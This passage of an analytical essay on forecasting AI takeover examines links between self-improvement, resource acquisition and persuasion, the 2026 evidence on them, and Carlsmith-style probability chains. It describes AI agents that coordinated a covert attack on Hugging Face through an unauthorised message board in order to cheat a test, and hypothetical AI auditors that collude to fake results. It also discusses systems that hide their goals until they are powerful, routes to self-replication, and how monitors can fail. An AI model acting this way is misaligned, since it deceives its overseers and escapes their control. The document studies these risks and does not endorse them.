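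Competition can produce the same concessions without any persuasion. Managers who fear losing to a rival may choose to automate their company's research. Competition then advances both pathways, and a defence against manipulation wouldn't slow either.

### Resources and persuasion

Wealth can buy advertising, lobbyists and lawyers, and it gives people a stake in the system that holds it. In the "production web", another of the stories that Martin examined, AI-run businesses serving different markets join into a network that pursues its own growth. People can see that they are losing control, but nobody stops the businesses, because they enrich their shareholders and win over their regulators. The AI systems don't need brilliant arguments to persuade anyone, because employees, investors and governments that depend on the income have their own reasons to defend the arrangement.

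Great wealth can also attract hostility. Christiano's point about confiscation applies here, since a government may want an AI system's assets as well as fear them. Whether resources increase or reduce an AI system's influence may therefore depend on how widely it shares the benefits and how visible its holdings are. It is harder to seize assets from an AI system that manages pension funds for millions of voters than from one that holds a large account in its own name.

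Persuasion leads to resources more directly, because an AI system can persuade investors to provide money, managers to provide access, and officials to award contracts. But a company that learns its AI adviser has deceived it may take back everything it handed over and warn others, so persuasion that succeeds for a year could leave the system with less than it started with.

Automation could give AI systems a large share of the economy without their persuading anyone, so a forecaster should not credit persuasion with transfers of control that would have happened anyway. Sotala points out that businesses automate work because machines can be cheaper, faster and more accurate. As narrower systems take over the routine tasks, the remaining work requires flexibility, which increases the incentive to develop general AI and turn control over to it.

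### When the direction is unclear

An AI system advising a government might have both a large budget and many supporters among ministers. The budget may have paid for projects that won the ministers over. The ministers may have liked the system's advice and voted to give it the budget. Or the system may have done its job well, which brought it money and supporters separately.

These explanations may be equally good for predicting what the system has, because money and support go together in all three. The differences matter for interventions. Freezing the budget will eventually weaken the system's support under the first explanation, but may do nothing to it under the other two. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that even if successful plans often pass through a certain state, such as holding a lot of money, choosing to reach that state doesn't necessarily make success more likely.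 Something else about the successful plans may explain the pattern.

Sometimes the influence runs both ways. Martin notes that competitive pressure leads people to make bad decisions, while decisions about regulation can strengthen or weaken that pressure. Dating the stages makes the loop easier to describe. Support in 2030 may lead to a larger budget in 2031, which may lead to more support in 2032. The forecaster can then draw each arrow from an earlier event to a later one and consider whether there is reason to believe that the first affects the second.

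### Do warning incidents help?

A warning incident is a visible failure short of takeover that may lead people to strengthen or weaken their defences. It can change the chances of all three pathways at once, and informed people disagree about whether it would raise or lower them.

The hopeful view is that incidents make people more cautious. Martin sets out an argument that people would be unlikely to keep deploying advanced AI after a series of worsening disasters, just as the nuclear powers did not keep using nuclear weapons in every war where they might have offered an advantage. He contrasts this with climate change, where countries kept industrialising and burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of harm appeared in the 1960s. Which comparison fits better depends partly on how long after the profits the damage occurs, and on who suffers it. A company has a much stronger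 reason to stop if its systems will harm it next week than if they may harm strangers in twenty years.

Even when people do respond, they may respond badly. Martin calls alignment "hackable" to the extent that people can keep AI systems behaving well by correcting problems as they appear. If corrections always work, incidents lead to safer systems. If they never work, the many failures that nobody can fix may persuade people to slow down. He thinks the most dangerous case is in between, where corrections work on weaker systems and then stop working on stronger ones. Each successful correction gives people more confidence, so they deploy more systems and hand over more decisions, until a very capable system fails in a way they can't correct.

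Sotala took the less hopeful view that catastrophes short of takeover damage the institutions that would have to respond. In discussing their original comparison, Clarke and Martin give the examples of AI advisers misleading politicians, surveillance systems failing catastrophically, and autonomous weapons malfunctioning. The harm from such events might outweigh their value as warnings. In one of Martin's additional scenarios, "compounding disasters", a series of medium-sized AI disasters leaves society so vulnerable that fairly unsophisticated AI systems can take over.

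The same incident can both prompt new safeguards and weaken the institutions responsible for them, and the balance probably depends on what the incident damages. If an AI trading system loses its owner a billion dollars, regulators can still act and have a better case for new rules. But if an AI system corrupts the regulators' own records, they are less able to respond.

The absence of incidents is also hard to interpret. Clarke and Martin describe an AI-run factory that colludes with its AI auditors to report excellent results without the revenue to match. If people discover the fraud, they get a warning. But if both systems can plan far enough ahead to expect discovery, they may behave well until they are much more powerful. Repeated short-term corrections could make this worse by rewarding systems that hide their goals. A decade without incidents might therefore mean that AI systems are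 safe or that they are waiting until they are more powerful, and a forecaster should not treat it as strong evidence for either without a way to tell which is true.

### Slow damage before a sudden takeover

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis explains how harms other than takeover might make a takeover easier. Her account relies on three features of complex systems: small changes can have disproportionate effects, disturbances spread between connected parts, and the results of a change can feed back into its causes.

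In her scenario for 2035, the attack on the power grids causes blackouts, which lead to financial collapse and riots. Years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation have already left people distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Without the earlier loss of trust, everyone might have recovered from the same blackouts after a terrible month.

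The important step toward takeover is the loss of resistance. Suppose AI-generated disinformation, most of it produced for ordinary commercial or political reasons, leads people to disbelieve official warnings. Years later, an AI system with an unrelated goal starts to seize communications networks. The distrust helps the system, even though neither it nor anyone else planned the two events together. A forecaster who treated the disinformation and the takeover attempt as independent would overestimate the chance that a government warning would unite people to stop the system.

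Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them. She also considers the objection that the cumulative effects are too complex to predict, and replies that a realistic account should include this complexity. She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody has checked such simulations against real events, the mechanism can justify adding an arrow to the map, but not a confident estimate of how strong the effect is.

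Some kinds of damage would also hinder the AI systems. A blackout across three continents would shut down data centres as well as government offices, and a collapse in trade would interrupt the supply of chips. Loss of trust in public institutions would more plausibly help a takeover, because it would weaken human opposition while leaving the AI systems running.

Kasirzadeh recommends limiting how many important systems are connected to any one superintelligent AI. This would make it harder for a single AI to gain resources across the whole economy, and it would keep institutions separate, so an AI would have to persuade them one at a time. She proposes the limit as protection against sudden catastrophe, so it may do less against accumulated damage from many smaller AI systems.

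### Several AI systems

Rival AI systems might check one another. A bank's AI could detect another system's fraud, and a system that gained nothing from a takeover might warn people about it. If so, any one system would be less likely to succeed in a takeover as the others grew more capable.

AI systems might also fail together. Different products can be versions of the same underlying model and may share its goals, so a hundred AI systems in a hundred companies may offer much less protection than a hundred independent ones would. Even systems with different goals could cooperate against people, as the factory and its auditors do in Clarke and Martin's example. Dung and Mai's argument about safeguards applies to AI overseers too, so the protection they offer together depends on whether they fail under the same conditions. Separate developers, training data and methods would make shared failure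 less likely, though competition may lead all the developers to take the same shortcuts.

Conflict between AI systems doesn't guarantee safety either. In Martin's "automated war", countries give AI systems control of drones, factories and surveillance. The systems represent their own countries faithfully, but they misjudge one another and their chances of winning, which leads to arms races and destructive wars that their operators can't call off. This would be a catastrophe even though the AI systems had successfully opposed each other, but it would not by itself be a takeover.

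Rivalry can make one pathway less likely and another more likely. It may prevent any one system from pulling far ahead through self-improvement, but it may also encourage companies and countries to give their own systems more resources and authority to keep up. A forecaster who adds rival systems to the map therefore needs an arrow for each effect.

### The six links between the pathways

The following table shows how progress on one pathway would probably affect the chance of success on another, other things being equal. The ratings are judgements about the quality of the arguments, not measurements of the size of the effect.

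| Link | Likely effect | Strength of argument | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement to resources | Raises, unless a fast takeover makes slow accumulation irrelevant | Strong | Yes: whether an AI system could keep what it gained |
| Resources to self-improvement | Raises | Strong | Yes: how far software can improve without more chips |
| Self-improvement to persuasion | Raises, but may also strengthen defences | Moderate | Yes: whether persuasion has hard limits, and whether attack or defence gains more |
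| Persuasion to self-improvement | Raises while people still approve the research | Moderate | Less so |
| Resources to persuasion | Unclear: wealth buys support but may provoke opposition | Moderate | Yes: whether governments would confiscate the wealth or come to depend on it |
| Persuasion to resources | Raises, unless people discover a deception | Strong | Less so |

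## What recent evidence shows about the pathways and their links

After mapping the links, a forecaster needs evidence on each pathway and, separately, on each link. A study can show that AI systems persuade people well without showing that persuasion helps them gain resources, or that resources help them persuade. Researchers have produced far more evidence about single pathways than about links. Most of it comes from tests in which people told an AI system what to do, so it measures the system's ability but not whether the system would use that ability against people's wishes.

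### How much AI speeds up AI research

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research and development is done by its Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work from AL0 to AL5 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

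At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. In August, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

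Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Another company could reasonably use a different threshold for when an AI is leading work rather than collaborating on it. The rise since February is more informative than the 26% figure, provided that Anthropic applied the same standard in both months.

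The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would still take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude presumably also speeds up some of the work it shares with people, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

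Anthropic addressed speed more directly in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. The company stated that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It also judged the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.

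METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026), and Anthropic considered METR's findings consistent with its own. The test was a useful outside check but a limited one, because METR had access to the model for ten working days, used five tasks, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

In November METR reported on a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and see internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that METR compared the recent rate of progress with the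 rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI systems doing AI research.

The September and November findings conflict less than they seem to. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate, short of a doubling. METR's estimate also depends on models the public hasn't seen. According to thezvi, including the latest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Still, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

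Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details might show other companies how to go faster, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. For now, a forecaster would do better to use the whole range from 1.3 to 3 than to treat a doubling as established.

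### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI progress could double in pace and still not keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether it would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their test for it multiplies three quantities:

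return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Each of the three quantities is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. If their product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

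Suppose that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1.5% more efficient, that 1% more efficient algorithms make a model 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% more capable model adds 0.8% to research effort. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.6, so each 1% increase in research effort would lead to a further increase of only 0.6%, and the gains would fade. Growth in a population of digital researchers fades in the same way when each doubling leads to less than one further doubling.

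To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested that each point had raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the loop was about 60% as strong as the test required.

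They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and thought the return had been rising, so they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Several inputs are also very uncertain. The estimates they collected of growth in algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year, and they found no public data on how much computing power companies spend on running AI systems as researchers.

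METR's later finding doesn't contradict this result, because Anthropic's progress can speed up partly through extra staff and chips, which the test holds fixed. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A doubled pace is therefore not proof of a runaway process, though the 9% doesn't rule one out, since the trend is upward.

A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving as much at the broader tasks that people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts. For example, suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would fall only by half, and progress would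 stall until something improved the other process. So evidence of faster AI research should not automatically raise a forecaster's estimate of how well AI systems could run a business or win over a government.

### Copies and resources

An AI system that could copy itself onto computers it had obtained would be much harder to switch off. In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills this would require. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 counting only the hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks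 and with keeping copies running reliably, and the researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

Those results no longer show what AI systems can do, since developers have released far more capable models, but the scoring still matters for interpreting newer tests. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries has only about a 7% chance on any one try. A model may realistically get ten tries when nobody is watching, but not if people shut it down after its first failed theft. Passing the tests separately also doesn't show that a model can combine the skills to carry out the whole sequence.

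Companies are meanwhile giving AI systems many resources. In August, about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent took it. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's more than one billion decisions, or over 20,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which Anthropic passed about 50 to people.

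Anthropic still controls the computers those agents run on, so their number measures how much work people have delegated, not how much AI systems have taken. Oversight at this scale also relies heavily on automation. If the monitors were AI models with the same weaknesses as the agents, both could fail at the same time, as Dung and Mai warned about safeguards in general.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

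An incident in July 2026 provided much stronger evidence that copies can act together. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two investigators from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had communicated through a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

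Before this incident, a forecaster could reasonably have treated the risk of copies cooperating against their developer's wishes as speculative. A forecaster who does so now needs to justify it. But the 1,200 agents had the same developer and took part in the same incident, so they are one example of large-scale coordination rather than 1,200 independent observations, and they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often it happens.

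The attack was also far from a takeover. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and people could investigate them afterwards. A commenter on an article about the incident suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communication and concealment became useful for doing so. If so, the case supports Omohundro's argument that a system can cause harm while pursuing a harmless-looking goal. It provides less support for the idea that current systems pursue lasting power, because a system pursuing only a better test result would have no further use for the companies it broke into.

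Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote the article for the blog Planned Obsolescence. In her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The response so far illustrates how a warning incident can lead to both caution and resistance. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training and that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. But President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

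METR's November finding doesn't show that those calls for restraint failed. Its researchers were already at work when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, so most of the progress they measured happened earlier. A measurement covering the months after September would be better evidence of whether the incident changed what companies do.

### How persuasive AI systems have become

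Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having a conversation.

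The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare, let them choose the issues, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The following table gives each group's effect on agreement compared with the control group, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was:

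| Human persuaders | Number of people | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching, in which they practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Nobody in the first two experiments, before or after coaching, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average effect.

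The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they could write. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

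The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People talked to an AI system or a professional canvasser about Save the Children and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers were a strong comparison because their company had raised money for the same charity for seven years, though they normally work face to face rather than by text.

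Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also offered participants in the charity experiment another £1, about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

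An AI system trying to gain political control would face very different conditions. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for about 14 minutes, while many real people would ignore the message. They had nothing to lose by changing their rating of a policy, and at most £1 by donating. A minister who gives an AI system control of an essential service may lose their job, and usually needs the agreement of colleagues, lawyers and voters. Opponents can also argue back, perhaps using an equally persuasive AI. Even if everyone in a country briefly became somewhat more favourable to AI rule, that would not transfer any legal power.

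The experiments may still miss some of the danger. An AI system could talk to the same official every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. The system might also need to persuade only a few people with unusual access, such as the staff who check its behaviour. But persuading a few people is a different task from shifting average opinion, and the experiments didn't test whether anyone would hand over access, money or authority to an AI system that would try to keep them.

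### Do these abilities rise together?

If general ability drives progress on all three pathways, a single improvement in AI could make all of them more dangerous. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI statistically analyzed models' scores on a range of benchmarks to look for shared ability. One general factor explained much of the variation, because a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. A second, smaller factor distinguished models that were good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Claude models.

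This is good evidence that many abilities rise together, but benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They rarely test whether a model can hold on to stolen money or keep a politician's loyalty. A strong correlation can also result from time alone. As children grow up, for example, their shoe sizes and reading ages rise together. Similarly, developers tend to improve many things from one model to the next, so two abilities can rise together even when neither depends on the other.

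Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 compare abilities more closely related to the pathways. The company rated the model's AI research ability as equal to or slightly higher than that of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 also equalled or beat the earlier model on every reported cybersecurity test. But a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was slightly less capable at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. The models were broadly similar in all three abilities, but the abilities did not change exactly together. One pair of models from one company can't show how strongly these abilities are related in general, especially when the developer chose the tests.

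A model's persuasiveness may also depend on choices that have little to do with its general ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that post-training (further training that shapes how a model behaves) and the model's instructions mattered more than making the model larger. Post-training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, and instructions increased it by as much as 27%.

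These results make it less likely that persuasiveness rises in proportion to a model's capability. A small model with suitable training might be more persuasive than a large one without it. The 2026 experiments also support this, because the AI did no better than coached debaters when limits on message length and speed kept it from writing more than they did. Still, a system good at AI research might devise better training for persuasion, so self-improvement could make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

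A forecaster can conclude from this that the pathways share some ability, but the size of the overlap is uncertain. Using the correlation between benchmark scores as the correlation between takeovers would be a mistake. Suppose every model that becomes excellent at research also becomes excellent at persuasion, but governments have strong rules against AI systems running political campaigns. The abilities would be almost perfectly correlated, but a takeover through persuasion could still be much less likely than one through research.

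### What would show that one pathway helps another

Direct evidence of an enabling link would have to show that an AI system made progress on one pathway, used that progress on another, and would have done worse on the second without it. For example, an AI system might earn money by trading, spend it on lobbying, and then receive greater access to government computers. If officials had already decided to grant that access, the case would not show that resources helped persuasion.

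The best-supported link so far is from resources to self-improvement, though companies control the resources. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to produce better systems. They think this is plainly happening already. In their model, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 (an invented figure) would bring the total to 1.1, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration that the software loop could not produce alone. They expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly.

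This supports a link from money to better AI, but the people who decide to spend the revenue on chips can also decide to stop. AI systems that controlled their own income would not be subject to that check. So evidence that money helps a company build better AI doesn't establish how likely an AI system is to acquire money and use it to improve itself.

The Hugging Face incident is also weak evidence for a link between resource expansion and either of the other pathways. It showed that a large number of agents could combine their efforts, which is relevant to resource expansion, but the public findings don't show the agents using what they gained to redesign themselves or win political support. The comparison between limited and unlimited AI persuaders showed that writing more and faster helps an AI persuade people, but ordinary chatbots can already do that cheaply, so it doesn't establish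 that wealth increases persuasion. Extra money would more plausibly pay for more conversations than for more persuasive ones.

As of early November 2026, no public case appears to show an AI system using success on one of the three pathways to advance its own interests on another. This is mildly reassuring, but systems may be hiding what they do, and a long-range forecast also has to cover more capable future systems.

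Researchers could test some of the links in simulations. For instance, they could randomly assign budgets to AI agents in an artificial economy and measure how often the agents won votes from simulated officials. If agents with larger budgets won more often, but lost that advantage when they couldn't spend money on influence, that would be evidence that resources help persuasion. Real officials might be harder or easier to persuade, so the result would be better evidence of the link's direction than of its strength.

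## Choosing a model: chains, fault trees and networks

To turn a map of links into a probability, a forecaster has to choose a model, which is a rule for combining the parts. In a chain, or conjunctive, model, catastrophe needs all of several conditions, while in a list, or disjunctive, model, any one of them is enough. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a catastrophe can be no more likely than its least likely condition in a chain model, and no less likely than its most likely condition in a list model. Real catastrophes can mix the two, for example by happening if A and B are both true or if C is true.

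### Carlsmith's six conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used a chain to estimate the risk up to 2070. His estimate covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The last column of the table gives the running product of his figures.

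| Condition, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier conditions hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
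| 5. This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure assumes that all the earlier conditions hold. Carlsmith's fourth figure is a 65% chance that AI systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage if people could build APS systems, had strong reasons to, and found safe ones much harder to build. By his figures, the chance that all four conditions hold is 13.5%. A reader who wants to replace the fourth figure therefore has to assume that the first three conditions hold.

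Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He gave the second condition a 20% chance of failing because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without planning as a whole. He gave the third only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the complete disempowerment of humanity.

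In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the individual conditions. Doubling either of the 40% figures would produce a change of that size. The passage of time would also do so, since a forecaster who now regards the first two conditions as certain and leaves the other four unchanged gets 9.9%. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the conditions, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

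The figure closest to the probability of takeover is 5.4%, the product of the first five conditions' probabilities. The sixth condition is that losing control would be a catastrophe, which someone could doubt if they expected the AI systems to create a good future.

Carlsmith's chain groups the pathways together. He lists paying people, persuading them, threatening them and developing new technology among the ways an AI system might gain power, and success by any of these would count towards the fifth condition. This helps anyone who wants only a total, because they don't have to add up overlapping pathways. But a funder can't use the chain to tell how much of the 5.4% depends on persuasion.

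### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long chain can give too low an answer even if every figure in it looks reasonable. This criticism comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares applied it to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and argued that its 5% estimate was much too low.

Carlsmith had also included a shorter chain with three conditions: that people can build APS systems by 2070, that dangerous but attractive ones are much easier to build than safe ones, and that deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

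Soares's 77% comes from a chain, although *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses him as its example of a list model, so the difference in structure can't explain why his answer is fifteen times Carlsmith's. They disagreed about AI itself. Soares thought that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage without also being capable of killing everyone, and that people would ignore the warning if one did appear. As evidence, he cited people's weak response to the warning COVID-19 gave about future pandemics. Carlsmith thought that if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, this might lead to research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them.

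The length of the chain did make some difference. When Soares quickly estimated probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's conditions, he got 69%, eight percentage points lower than with three conditions. He took this as a sign that he had partly committed the fallacy himself. The drop might be larger for someone less alert to the fallacy.

One cause is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain may give each step about 50%. Multiplying three such steps gives 12.5%, and multiplying six gives about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lay between these two results and worried that the estimate mostly reflected the method.

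Another cause is failing to update on the earlier steps. Soares argued that if the first two stages of a forecast happen, some underlying force is probably driving all of them. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, where each of six steps towards takeover has a 90% chance of happening, or careful, where each has a 40% chance. The first step then has a 65% chance. A forecaster who uses 65% for all six steps gets a 7.5% chance of takeover.

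But each step that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless. The correct conditional probabilities rise from 65% to 75%, 82%, 86%, 88% and 89%, and their product is about 27%. The forecaster who stayed at 65% gave the right probability for each step on its own but underestimated the combined probability by a factor of more than three. Carelessness is a common cause of the steps in this example, and it is easy to miss because the chain has no step for it.

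The chain can also leave out routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepted that his estimate was a lower bound for this reason. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second condition requires, or deploy one by accident when deployment didn't look attractive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases, and told Soares he did not think they made up as much as half of the risk.

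### How Carlsmith answered

Carlsmith had listed these dangers in the report. He replied that forecasters can't simply use fewer steps, because some claims need many things to be true. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judged this as a single event would probably overestimate its likelihood. He thought a forecaster needs judgement to divide an argument into as many parts as it actually has, and to make any underlying force a separate condition. In the example of the two worlds, that would mean asking first whether the world is careless.

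He agreed that some such forces might connect his conditions, and suggested rapid AI progress and general incompetence in society. But he thought other conditions were largely unrelated, such as how hard it is to make AI systems safe and how soon people can build them. If he is right, the correction for his chain is smaller than in the invented example, where one cause affected all six steps equally.

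His two versions both come to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he deliberately made the figures consistent and said he had become used to thinking in terms of the six conditions.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of survival. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if *any* of his conditions fails, and he put the probability of that at about 95%. Soares objected that this doesn't test the original estimate, because it only turns the chain of conditions for catastrophe into a list of ways to survive. Cautious probabilities would raise the survival estimate just as they lowered the catastrophe estimate.

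Soares argued that a better test is to write a chain for survival as well. Suppose that to survive until 2070 humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offered these figures only to show how such an argument works. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three to survive, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. Critics likewise object that chains for catastrophe include steps that catastrophe doesn't require.

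The two chains are therefore most useful together. If a forecaster gets 5% from a chain for catastrophe and 22.5% from a chain for survival, the remaining 72.5% of futures don't meet the full conditions of either chain, but each still ends in catastrophe or survival. The forecaster has to divide that 72.5% between the two outcomes before giving a total.

Another reason to think about survival directly is that a chain for catastrophe encourages people to imagine one AI system or one developer, but lasting safety requires that *nobody* deploys a system capable of taking over. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. A forecaster can allow for this by asking what a safe situation would look like, such as an enforced agreement between all the major developers or safe AI systems able to stop dangerous ones, and then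 estimating the chance of reaching it.

### When chains and lists give the same answer

A chain and a list are two ways of sorting the same futures, so they should give the same probability of takeover if both are complete. Suppose that in 200 out of 1,000 futures, widely used AI systems have goals that people would reject. In 60 of those 200, the systems gain enough power to take control, and in 30 of those 60, people fail to take it back. The chain gives 20% × 30% × 50% = 3%.

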